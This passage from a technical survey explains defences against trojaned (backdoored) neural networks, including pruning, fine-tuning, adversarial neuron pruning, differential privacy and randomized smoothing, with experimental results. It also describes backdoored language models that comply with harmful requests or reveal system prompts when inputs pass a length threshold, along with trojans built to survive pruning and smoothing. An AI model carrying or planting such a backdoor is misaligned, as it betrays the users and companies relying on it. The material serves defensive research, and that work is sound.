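Research on language models gives further reason for doubt. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly suppresses unwanted abilities rather than removing them. When they used latent adversarial training to make models forget unwanted knowledge, the models needed more examples to relearn it than after standard unlearning methods. That suggests a deeper change to the weights, but the models could still relearn the material. A researcher could test a repaired model in a similar way, by training it on the customer's next dataset and measuring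 the ASR again, but only if they already knew the trigger.

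## Pruning and fine-tuning

A customer can also try to repair a delivered model without searching for the trigger. Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve a trojan. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on clean data, in the hope that the trojan fades. Like the repairs in the previous section, both methods change the model, so the customer needs access to its weights. Nearly all versions also need clean data that the customer trusts, although a few hundred images may be enough.

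### Neurons that are quiet on clean inputs

Pruning relies on something Gu and colleagues noticed in their BadNets experiments. Some neurons in a trojaned network responded to the trigger but hardly ever to clean images. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in trojaned face-recognition and speech-recognition networks. A neuron in these networks typically computes

output = max(0, w · a + b)

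where a is the list of outputs from the previous layer, w is the neuron's weights and b is a constant called the bias. When the sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero.

Suppose a neuron has a bias of -1.2, and w · a is about 1.0 on clean images and 4.0 on images with the trigger. The neuron outputs 0 on clean images and 2.8 on triggered ones. Removing it changes nothing on clean images, but the later layers no longer receive its signal that the trigger is present.

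Liu and colleagues' method, Fine-Pruning, looks for such neurons in the last convolutional layer, where the network combines the features that earlier layers have found:

1. Run clean examples through the model and record each neuron's average output.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure accuracy on clean examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
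5. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. Pruning then removes the trojan's neurons, which lowers the attack success rate (ASR), and after that it starts to remove neurons that the model needs for its real task. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the ASR dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed. A customer who doesn't know the trigger can't see the ASR drop, so they can only prune until clean accuracy suffers and hope that the trojan's neurons were removed first.

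### What Fine-Pruning removed

Liu and colleagues tested the sunglasses and noise trojans described earlier, along with a traffic-sign trojan triggered by a Post-it note. The sign attacker accepts any wrong label, so for that trojan they defined the ASR as the share of the model's clean accuracy that the trigger removes. The table gives the ASR after each repair. When they used pruning alone, they stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by about 4%.

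| Trojan | No repair | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, noise | 77.0% | 13% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs, Post-it | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Fine-tuning alone did little to the sign trojan, as the invented neuron illustrates. The neuron outputs zero on every clean image, and would still do so after a tiny change to its weights. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, so training on clean images doesn't change them. Pruning removes such neurons, and fine-tuning then recovers the accuracy lost in pruning. After both steps, clean accuracy was 0.2 percentage points lower for speech, unchanged for faces and 2.4 points higher for signs.

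Fine-tuning also took only minutes on fast graphics cards, while training one of these networks from scratch can take days. But Fine-Pruning did less well in later tests with more kinds of trigger. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, it left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 79%.

### Trojans that share neurons with the real task

An attacker doesn't have to use quiet neurons. A neuron can output any positive number, so a trojan can depend on how strongly a neuron responds, not only on whether it responds. Liu and colleagues built trojans of this kind, which use the same neurons as the model's real task, and pruning alone failed against them. Pruning reduced the face trojan's ASR only after the model's clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Reducing the speech trojan's ASR to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary version.

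When a trojan shares neurons with the clean task, fine-tuning can weaken it, because clean inputs activate those neurons and produce gradients for them. Fine-Pruning cut the attack success rate to 0% for faces and speech and to 36.6% for signs. Fine-tuning alone left it at 0% for faces, 52.0% for speech and 41.9% for signs.

Liu and colleagues argue that a customer should still prune, because an attacker who expected only fine-tuning would go back to the ordinary trojan. Their results support this for signs, where the ordinary trojan survived fine-tuning much better than the shared-neuron trojan, but not for speech, where it survived slightly worse. Even so, Fine-Pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning alone in all six comparisons. Liu and colleagues don't guarantee that it would stop an attacker who prepared for both pruning and fine-tuning.

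A trojan can also escape pruning if it does not depend heavily on a small group of neurons. Grond, designed by Xu, Koffas and colleagues, is one such trojan. They tested 12 published attacks and found that even those with well-hidden triggers left neurons that stood out, which made the attacks vulnerable to pruning and fine-tuning. Grond withstood four pruning and five fine-tuning defences better than the 12 attacks did.

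### Adversarial neuron pruning

A neuron's average activity is only a rough guide to what it does. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) instead measured how much damage small changes to a neuron can cause. Their method applies the idea of adversarial training to the model's neurons rather than its inputs.

They started from an experiment on three CIFAR-10 networks, one honest and two trojaned. They left the images clean and searched for changes to the neurons' weights and biases that would raise the loss:

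maximise over δ and ξ, each between -ε and ε: L( (1 + δ) * w, (1 + ξ) * b )

Each neuron has its own δ, which scales its weights, and its own ξ, which scales its bias. For the same limit ε, the trojaned networks made more errors than the honest one, and most of those errors were predictions of the attacker's target label, even though no image contained a trigger. Poisoning had also given one trojaned network more training examples of the target class. To check whether this imbalance was the cause, Wu and Wang trained an honest network on equally unbalanced data. Its error rate was close to that of the ordinary honest network.

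The invented neuron shows how a trojan might switch on without its trigger. With ε at 0.4, the search can raise the weighted sum on a clean image from 1.0 to 1.4 and shrink the bias from -1.2 to -0.72, which raises the output from 0 to 0.68.

Adversarial neuron pruning looks for neurons like this by giving each one a mask value m between 0 and 1:

minimise over m: α * L(m * w, b) + (1 - α) * [ the maximum over δ and ξ of L( (m + δ) * w, (1 + ξ) * b ) ]

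The first term keeps the masked model accurate on clean images, the second keeps it accurate when its neurons are altered, and α sets the balance between them. If the invented neuron's mask is 0, the worst change within the limit gives 0.4 - 0.72 = -0.32, so the neuron stays off. A neuron that matters for accuracy on clean images will tend to keep a high mask value, because lowering the mask would raise the first term.

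The procedure is short:

1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images and a random set of changes to the neurons, then move the changes one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Adjust the masks to lower the combined loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 2,000 times in the main tests.
5. Remove every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2.

The method does not fine-tune the network after pruning. It also needs little data, because it learns one number per neuron. The ResNet-18 that Wu and Wang used has 4,810 neurons but about 11 million weights.

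They tested it on six CIFAR-10 trojans with different amounts of clean data. The table shows average results, with clean accuracy before the slash and ASR after it. Before any repair, clean accuracy averaged 94.0% and ASR averaged 97.6%.

| Clean images | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88.9% / 43.6% | 90.4% / 34.2% | 87.5% / 2.1% |
| 500 | 90.5% / 12.4% | 92.0% / 21.3% | 92.5% / 1.2% |
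| 5,000 | 87.1% / 2.1% | 86.7% / 2.2% | 93.5% / 1.9% |

With 5,000 images, all three methods nearly removed the trojans, and adversarial neuron pruning's main advantage was higher clean accuracy. Only adversarial neuron pruning worked reliably with 50 images.

Its success depends on the settings. Against a trojan that blends random noise into the image, one search step left an ASR of 65.2% with ε at 0.1 and 0.5% with ε at 0.4. Ten steps with ε at 0.4 left 31.3%, because the stronger search made too many harmless neurons look suspicious. A customer can't choose between these settings by measuring the ASR, because the trojan is unknown. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the method on a known attack first, and their settings carried over between the trojans they tried.

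### The same repair on different copies of a trojan

Such transfer can fail even when the trojan stays the same. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained 14 CIFAR-10 models with the same patch trojan, repeating the whole process from poisoning onwards for each one. They applied the same repairs to every model, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set, and counted a trojan as cleared if its ASR fell to 5% or less.

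| Repair | Models cleared | Mean ASR afterwards | Highest ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 0 of 14 | 85.6% | 94.0% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 1 of 14 | 61.3% | 91.4% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 14 of 14 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Fine-Pruning, 20% pruned | 10 of 14 | 6.2% | 31.8% |
| Fine-Pruning, 40% pruned | 14 of 14 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 3 of 14 | 50.9% | 96.5% |

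Whether fine-tuning worked depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Fine-Pruning with 20% of neurons removed cleared most of the models but left one with an attack success rate (ASR) of nearly 32%. A defence that works on one trojaned model may therefore fail on another, even when both contain the same trojan.

The poor result for adversarial neuron pruning seems to come from its stopping rule. Xu and colleagues stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by two points, which removed too few neurons. When they pruned a fixed 20% instead, the method cleared the trojan from five of eight models but ruined two others. On BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of trojan attacks and defences, it cleared a patch trojan from all 11 models. But the pruning threshold there was chosen using the ASR on test images, which can't be measured without the trigger.

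Results also varied between experimental set-ups. With the benchmark's fine-tuning settings, fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all 11 of the benchmark's models, but from only one of eight in Xu and colleagues' own set-up, which used a different network and half as much poison. Against four other trojans, fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and neural attention distillation succeeded in only one of 69 attempts in total.

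### How much accuracy a repair costs

Xu and colleagues point out that the repair used to remove a trojan might also harm a model that has none. Published comparisons usually report the clean accuracy that a trojaned model loses during repair, and readers tend to attribute this loss to removing the trojan. To measure the harm to a model without a trojan, Xu and colleagues trained a nearly identical version of each trojaned model with almost no poisoned data, too little to plant a trojan, and repaired it in the same way.

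On the benchmark's patch trojan, fine-tuning lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, Fine-Pruning by 1.05 and adversarial neuron pruning by 2.49. The last figure rose to 6.44 when the researchers set the pruning threshold without looking at the ASR, as a customer would have to. These losses matter because a customer who repairs every downloaded model will mostly repair models without trojans.

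In Xu and colleagues' set-up, Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy much less when it had more clean data. An unpoisoned model lost 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points with all of it. A table that reports the accuracy loss without the amount of clean data is therefore hard to use.

In Wu and Wang's results, by contrast, Fine-Pruning lost about 2 points of clean accuracy with 500 images and about 7 with 5,000. They suggest that a network can fit 500 images without changing much, so it keeps more of its original accuracy. More data therefore doesn't always reduce the accuracy lost in this repair, but the customer can at least measure clean accuracy directly.

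A repair can raise a model's accuracy by finishing its training rather than by removing a trojan. The benchmark's version of WaNet, the trojan that warps the image, had a setting that kept the learning rate from falling, which left its models poorly trained. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and neural attention distillation raised the accuracy of matching models trained without poisoned data by an average of 1.84 points. After Xu and colleagues corrected the setting, the same repairs lowered it by 0.78 points.

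### Pruning image segmentation models

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so a trojan can make it label a car as road without changing the labels elsewhere in the image. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested pruning against such trojans in models for driving scenes. They removed the least active 1%, 5% or 10% of channels in the final layer, without fine-tuning afterwards.

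Pruning had almost no effect on the attack success rate (ASR). For the trojan that makes the model label cars as road, the ASR fell from 94.3% to 93.4% when 10% of channels were pruned. Across the six new types of trojan that Zhang and colleagues tested, it never fell by more than about 1.5 percentage points. They suggest that segmentation models spread the trigger's features over many places and channels.

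That may be true, but the experiment tested only light pruning. Liu and colleagues had to remove at least 68% of the neurons in a layer before the ASR dropped, nearly seven times the largest share removed here. The experiment shows that light pruning doesn't work on these models. Heavier pruning might work, but it could also make a segmentation model much less accurate.

### Damping neurons in language models

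A trojan in a language model may affect a whole answer rather than one label, and the model's neurons don't simply switch on and off. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore look for a working trigger before choosing which neurons to prune. Their method, DeCNIP, addresses trojans that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

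The search begins with three exclamation marks in front of a set of harmful requests. It replaces the marks with other tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, to make the model's output on those requests more like its output on ordinary ones. Strings that often produce harmful answers go on a list of suspected triggers. Most were gibberish unrelated to the attacker's phrase, but they worked about as well as the original triggers.

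DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation with and without a suspected trigger. The main test selects a neuron when both averages are positive and

A_trig - A_normal > η and (A_trig - A_normal) / A_normal > λ

For Llama 2, one of the models, η was 1 and λ was 0.25. A neuron whose activation rose from 2.0 to 3.2, an increase of 1.2 or 60%, would qualify, but one whose activation rose from 6.0 to 7.2 would not, because the same increase is only 20%. In some parts of the network, the method also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough amount. It multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small damping factor instead of deleting the neurons. This affected about 0.1% of a model's neurons on average.

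Li and colleagues tested five models with four trojans each. Before repair, the mean attack success rate on 712 harmful requests was 65.2%. Repair lowered it to 2.9% with the suspected triggers and 2.5% with the attackers' original triggers. An ordinary pruning method left it at 29.9%, and fine-tuning on safety data left it at 22.6%. The repaired models kept about 97% of their performance on normal tasks.

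The customer needs the weights and two small sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, but not the original training data. However, the experiment counted a string as a suspected trigger only if its success rate was at least 90% of the original trigger's, and a customer wouldn't know the original trigger's rate. The paper also gives two values for the damping factor, 0.01 and 0.1. The difference matters because very small factors badly damaged the models' normal abilities.

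Finding a suspected trigger doesn't prove that the model has a trojan. The search is adapted from a technique for finding text that makes ordinary safety-trained models answer harmful requests, so it could also succeed on a model without a trojan. Like targeted latent adversarial training, it would probably miss a trojan whose bad behaviour differs from the kind it targets.

### Trojans that survive a customer's own fine-tuning

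Many customers never try to remove backdoors from the models they download. They fine-tune a model for their own task and may assume that this removes anything hidden in it. The traffic-sign trojan in the BadNets experiments survived such retraining in a weaker form, and newer models show the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their trojaned segmentation models for ten passes over clean driving images. The car-to-road trojan still had an ASR of 90.5% when the clean data equalled 1% of the dataset, 62.0% at 5%, and 52.9% at 10%. Across the six new types of trojan, fine-tuning with 10% clean data left ASRs between 49% and 58%.

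In Li and colleagues' tests, the effect of fine-tuning on safety data depended heavily on the model. It cut the mean attack success rate from 67.9% to 1.2% in Qwen2.5, but only from 82.4% to 54.1% in Llama 2. The safety data taught the models to refuse harmful requests, which is the behaviour the trojans had undermined. A customer facing an unknown trojan will rarely have data that targets its effect so directly.

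*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trojan triggered by the length of the input, so the text itself can be ordinary. Once a prompt passes a certain length, the model reveals its system prompt, the private instructions that a company gives it. With the threshold at 64 tokens, the trojan worked on every test prompt of 67 or 68 tokens, including with system prompts that were not in its training data.

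The researchers planted this trojan with a dataset of programming tasks, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a clean model given the same fine-tuning, so the customer's accuracy test would not have revealed the trojan. Training on news topics teaches a model little about when to reveal a system prompt, which may be why so much of the trojan survived.

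A customer's clean data will often contain long inputs with correct answers, which should teach the model to ignore the length trigger, but a related experiment suggests that it may take many of them. The researchers planted length triggers in news classifiers and mixed clean examples of the triggering length into the poisoned training data. Increasing the number of these examples from 20 to 100 lowered the ASR of a trigger that required one exact length from 96.9% to 78.1%. With 100 examples, a trigger that accepted any length above a threshold still had an ASR of 94.9%. Because the clean examples were present while the model learned the trojan, the experiment doesn't show how well they would work in later fine-tuning.

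## Random weights, noise and smoothing

The repairs so far all look for either a perturbation that acts like the trigger or the neurons that respond to it. Other defences add randomness instead. A trojan has to respond to one particular pattern almost every time, so noise in the right place could make it unreliable. The model's real task might suffer less because it draws on many features at once.

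A defence can add random noise to the weights, the training updates or the inputs. Noise in the weights disturbs a trojan that is already in the model. Noise in the training updates limits how much the model learns from any few examples, so a small amount of poisoned data may never create a trojan. Noise in the inputs masks the trigger. The choice affects which attacks the defence can counter. Noisy training updates, for example, can't affect a trojan that somebody edits into the weights after training.

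### Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary network has one number for each weight. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight is a probability distribution, usually a bell curve with its own mean and spread. Training starts from an initial guess at these distributions, p(w), and revises it with Bayes' theorem:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) * p(w) / p(D)

Here w stands for the weights and D for the training data. The exact answer is too expensive to compute for a network, so the trainer settles for a simpler distribution close to it. To classify an image x, the user draws S sets of weights at random, runs the network with each and averages the results:

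p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) * [ p(y | x, w₁) + ... + p(y | x, w_S) ]

In *Backdoor Attacks on Bayesian Neural Networks using Reverse Distribution*, Pan and Mishra (2022) describe Bayesian neural networks as inherently immune to existing trojan attacks. They argue that the networks' randomness disturbs the trigger's features, and that training discourages large changes in output when the input changes only slightly.

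Neither argument is convincing for poisoned data. Under Bayes' theorem, every training example counts as evidence, including the poisoned ones, so weights that respond to the trigger become more probable. If enough examples pair a yellow square with the label "speed limit", most of the sampled networks should learn the link, and so will their average. A patch also isn't a small change to the image.

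The invented neuron from the discussion of pruning has a weighted sum, including the bias, of 2.8 on triggered images and -0.2 on clean ones, and it switches on when the sum is positive. If random weights make the sum vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the trigger almost always switches the neuron on. With a standard deviation of 2, the trigger still switches it on in 92% of draws, but clean images also switch it on in 46% of draws. Noise on that scale would probably harm the model's real task before it stopped the trojan.

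### Learned trojans and merged trojans

An attacker who controls the finished model can train a separate trigger detector and merge it into the weights, without poisoning the data. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) lists several other attacks that work without poisoned data.

Pan and Mishra tested both kinds of trojan on IRIS (measurements of flowers from three species), MNIST and CIFAR-100. In ordinary networks, both reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% when the trigger was strong enough. In Bayesian networks, the learned trojan reached 42% on IRIS and the merged one 60%, while neither exceeded 25% on CIFAR-100. Random guesses would hit the target a third of the time on IRIS and 1% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. An ASR of 42% on IRIS is therefore a poor result for the attacker, but one near 25% on CIFAR-100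 would still be a serious threat.

Pan and Mishra then designed an adaptive attack that reached an ASR of 100%. It merges a trigger detector into weights that are distributions without changing the architecture the customer ordered, which was assumed to be impossible. A dishonest provider could do this, so a customer who outsources the training of a Bayesian network can't rely on its randomness to protect against backdoors.

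The evidence that Bayesian networks resist poisoned data is also thin. It comes from one existing attack, and the paper gives a baseline accuracy of 99.5% without naming a dataset. An eight-layer network like the one in the paper wouldn't normally come close to that on new CIFAR-100 images. Other evidence for the robustness of Bayesian networks concerns evasion attacks, not trojans. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found them much more robust to perturbations computed for an ordinary network.

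### Differentially private training

Differential privacy was invented to protect people whose records are in a dataset. It requires that adding or removing one record hardly changes the result, which also limits what one poisoned example can do. A training method is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D' that differ in one example, and any set of possible models M,

P(D produces a model in M) ≤ e^ε * P(D' produces a model in M) + δ

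The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. This ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget of adversarial training, which is also called epsilon. The small number δ allows for rare failures.

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes each training step as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
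3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking any that is longer than a limit C to length C.
4. Add the gradients together, add random noise in proportion to C, and update the weights.

Suppose a batch has 99 clean examples with gradients of length 1 and one poisoned example with a gradient of length 20. Without clipping, the poisoned example can move the weights as much as 20 clean ones. Setting C to 1 shortens its gradient to 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in every direction, that is half the size of the noise. A feature that 90 clean examples share can produce a combined gradient of length up to 90, so the model still learns it.

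*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, says that clipping gradients and adding noise are particularly suited to countering poisoned data, because gradients computed from such data tend to be longer than clean ones and to point in a different direction. Clipping limits their length, and the noise reduces the difference in direction.

The formal guarantee weakens quickly as more examples are poisoned, because k changed examples multiply the privacy budget, ε, by k. Suppose ε is 1 and a model trained on clean data would give a triggered image the target label with a probability of 0.1%. Ignoring δ, one poisoned example can raise that probability to at most 0.27%, and five can raise it to at most 15%. With seven, the limit is above 100%, so it no longer restricts the probability. Protection against hundreds of poisoned examples therefore has to be tested experimentally.

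### What private training did to trojans

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, put a 4 by 4 patch on CIFAR-10 images from one class and labelled them as another. When they poisoned half of the class, an undefended network had 91.24% clean accuracy and an ASR of 98.1%. When they poisoned a tenth of the class, or about 500 images, DP-SGD with a privacy budget of 2 kept the ASR at or below 1% with 88.67% clean accuracy. The two ASRs aren't directly comparable, because the undefended network was trained on more poisoned images. At a fixed privacy budget, the ASR rose with the amount of poison.

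Private training did much worse in Gao and colleagues' tests on seven trojans, with lower clean accuracy and an average attack success rate of about 76%. This is probably partly because Razmi and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet and trained only its final layers, which is easier. They also tested only one simple patch. A customer who does the same has to trust the pretrained network, since private fine-tuning only limits what the model learns from the new data.

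Razmi and colleagues found that the clipping limit, the amount of noise, the optimiser and the learning rate also affected the outcome, which they think explains why earlier studies disagreed. The trojan could survive when the learning rate was low, the noise heavy and the clipping limit small. Razmi and colleagues suspect that a network trained this way hardly learns what normal images look like but still learns the trigger, which is striking and always the same.

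The most effective defence in their main comparison worked without noise. It trains 200 "teacher" networks on separate parts of the data, has them vote on labels for a public dataset, and trains a "student" network on the examples where the teachers strongly agree. Under the lighter poisoning, it kept the ASR at or below 1% with 85.02% clean accuracy, but without noise it offers no privacy guarantee. Another method, which adds noise only to the labels, reached 89.53% accuracy in less than half of DP-SGD's training time. Its guarantee covers only changed labels, so it doesn't apply to clean-label poisoning.

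Private training can also suppress trojans in language models. In *Amulet* (2025), DP-SGD with a privacy budget of 1 suppressed a trojan in a 3-billion-parameter model when there were few poisoned examples, and lowered accuracy by at most 7.6 percentage points from 95.76%. A budget of 8 lowered accuracy by at most 2 points but suppressed the trojan less. The paper also cites conflicting studies, one of which found that private models can be more susceptible to poisoning than undefended ones. Another attributed the protection to gradient clipping alone, with privacy budgets too loose to guarantee anything.

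*DP-InstaHide* (2021) trains on mixtures of images with added noise to try to avoid the loss of accuracy. It proves that mixing k images makes the privacy guarantee at least k times stronger than that of a simple noise method. But when Gao and colleagues tested image mixing (mixup) without the added noise, it did little against dirty-label trojans.

### Randomized smoothing and the certified radius

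Private training limits the influence of poisoned data but does not establish whether a particular prediction is safe. Randomized smoothing can provide a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within stated limits would change a prediction.

Smoothing began as a defence against evasion. The user makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority vote. Moving the input slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change far. For noise with a standard deviation of σ, the vote stays the same for any change with an L2 size below the certified radius

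R = (σ/2) * [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) - Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here p_A is the winning label's share of the vote and p_B is the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the vote is 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.25 * (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The checkerboard patch from the earlier example has an L2 size of 2.6, so this certificate wouldn't cover it.

A larger σ increases the radius only if the model can still recognise the noisy images. The number of votes also limits the radius, because a finite sample can't prove that the true share is 100%. With σ at 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, 1,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of about 1.2, and 10,000 certify about 1.6.

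### Adding noise to the training set

This certificate assumes a fixed model, so it covers how the model's vote changes when the input changes, but not how the vote would differ if the training data had been clean. A certificate against poisoning has to cover both the attacker's changes to the training set and the trigger on the test input. Researchers therefore treat training and prediction as a single function that takes a training set and a test input and returns a label. They smooth this function by adding noise to the training set and training a model on the result, repeating both steps for every vote.

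In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) did this with handwritten ones and sevens in pure black and white. They trained 10,000 small networks on noisy versions of the same 100 digits. The noise left each pixel and label unchanged with 90% probability. For 36% of test images, they could guarantee the correct answer against an attacker who changes at most two pixels or labels in total across the training set and the test image.

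Even the smallest dirty-label trojan exceeds that limit, because it needs one changed pixel in a training image, one false label and one changed pixel in the test image. Wang and colleagues say the method has limited effectiveness and present it as proof that such certificates are possible.

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used bell-curve noise and measured the trigger by its L2 size. If r training images carry the same trigger, the certificate covers triggers up to the radius above divided by √r. With a radius of 0.64, it covers a trigger of size 0.1 in 41 training images, or one of size 0.064 in 100. A trigger of size 0.1 could change one colour value in one pixel by a tenth of its range.

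Their tests used triggers of that size. They fine-tuned 1,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 200 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the results for a one-pixel trigger. The last two columns cover only triggered images that fooled an ordinary network.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Clean accuracy, RAB | Triggered images RAB labelled correctly | Triggered images with a certified correct label |
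|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

Clean accuracy fell very little, but most triggered images received no certificate and more than half received a wrong label. On MNIST, activation clustering led to correct labels for 64.3% of triggered images, though it comes with no guarantee. Weber and colleagues also tried smoothing networks trained with differential privacy and saw no significant improvement.

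The guarantee does not fully cover dirty-label attacks. It ensures that the prediction would have been the same if the training images had carried no trigger, but the trigger-free training set still contains the attacker's false labels.

### Smaller training sets for each model

RAB keeps every poisoned example in every model's training set and relies on noise to hide the trigger. Bagging instead gives each model a small random sample of the data, so that many models get no poisoned examples. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves certificates for this approach. For example, if 60 of 60,000 training examples are poisoned and each model trains on 100 random examples, about 90% of the models get only clean data. Poison can then change at most about 10% of the votes, however large the trigger, so a label that leads by more than 20 percentage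 points is safe.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combined bagging with noise. In its test on handwritten ones and sevens, a clean-label attacker could change each poisoned image, and the test image, by up to 1 in L2 norm. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the method certified correct answers for more than 45% of test images. RAB certified almost no test images when more than 0.5% of the training data was poisoned.

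The difference follows from RAB's formula. MNIST has about 13,000 ones and sevens, so poisoning 0.5% of them means changing 65 images. If each image changes by 1, the whole training set changes by √65, or about 8. Noise of 0.5 can certify a change of at most about 1.6, even if 10,000 models all agree. Enough noise to cover a change of 8 would make the digits unreadable. With bagging, each model's sample contains only a few poisoned images, so much less noise is enough.

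On MNIST, with triggerless poisoning, the certificates were much better than plain bagging's when the attacker could make changes of size 1, but nearly the same for changes of size 2. Adding noise to the labels helped only in two-class tasks. Rose and Oprea point out that label noise is especially damaging because the label is the model's only information about the right answer. They trained 10,000 models for each MNIST task and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 task.

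Another approach adds noise to the test input and limits the poison's effect through private training or by training models on separate parts of the dataset. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) shows how to combine the two protections in one certificate. If the customer splits the data into 100 parts and trains a model on each, ten changed examples can affect at most ten models. The noise on the test input limits the trigger's effect on the other 90. With private training, the customer also has to train many models to estimate the vote, and accuracy falls.

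### Smoothing a downloaded language model

A customer can't add noise to the pretraining data of a downloaded language model, and training thousands of such models would be far too expensive. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the weights instead. The customer fine-tunes the model once on its own data, clipping the weights and adding noise to the layers nearest the output at every step. It then makes several copies of the fine-tuned model, each with different noise in those layers.

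When a text arrives, the method first looks for parts that might contain a trigger by changing, deleting or moving pieces and recording which edits alter the model's prediction most. It then edits the text at random, concentrating on the suspicious parts, and the copies of the model vote on a label.

The certificate covers a limited number of edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a token or swaps two neighbouring ones. A radius of 0.1 on a text of 40 tokens covers four edits. He et al. prove a larger radius than earlier smoothing methods and report better accuracy and robustness in their experiments. They add noise to the upper layers because they consider those layers the most vulnerable, so the method might have less effect on a trojan lower in the network. The certificate applies to a choice among fixed labels, such as whether a review is positive, but not to a model that writes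 free text or runs commands.

### When the whole neighbourhood is wrong

Smoothing only the inputs doesn't protect a customer from a malicious trainer, although it can be applied to a finished model without access to the weights or training data. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Smoothing assumes that the model is right about most inputs near a given input. A malicious trainer can make the model wrong throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input without noticeably changing its overall accuracy, because that neighbourhood is a tiny part of all possible inputs.

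Most of the noisy copies then receive the same wrong label, and the certificate covers that label because the radius measures only how stable a label is, not whether it is correct. If 95% of the noisy copies of a triggered stop sign are labelled "speed limit" and σ is 0.5, the formula gives a radius of 0.82.

Experiments suggest that ordinary trojans already behave like this. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, made 250 noisy copies of each test image and measured how much the predicted labels varied, using

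W = -Σ p_k * log(p_k)

where p_k is the share of copies that receive label k. W is zero when all copies get the same label and about 0.33 when they split 90 to 10. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, W was lower for images with a working trigger than for clean ones. The more successful the trojan, the more stable the predictions. The CIFAR-10 comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the team deliberately undertrained those networks to about 60% clean accuracy, which probably made their predictions on clean images less stable than usual.

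Stable predictions don't prove that a model has a trojan, either. Grosse and colleagues also saw them with some evasion perturbations, and with artificial triggers that trojan defences had reconstructed from clean models.

Goldwasser and colleagues add that an attacker who only poisons the data of an honest trainer can also defeat smoothing. This is consistent with the certificates for smoothed training, which cover the training set as well, but only within their stated limits. The group's own method for removing trojans without detecting them avoids the problem by querying the model at random points far from the suspicious input.

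### Guarantees that depend on who trains

The certificates for noisy training sets, bagging and private training assume that someone the customer trusts runs the training as described. They suit a customer who rents computers, controls the training and worries about the data. If an untrusted provider trains the models, the customer can't tell from the weights whether each model had its own noise or its own random sample. The language-model method requires less trust, since the pretrained model can be untrusted, but the customer still has to control the fine-tuning and the noise added afterwards.

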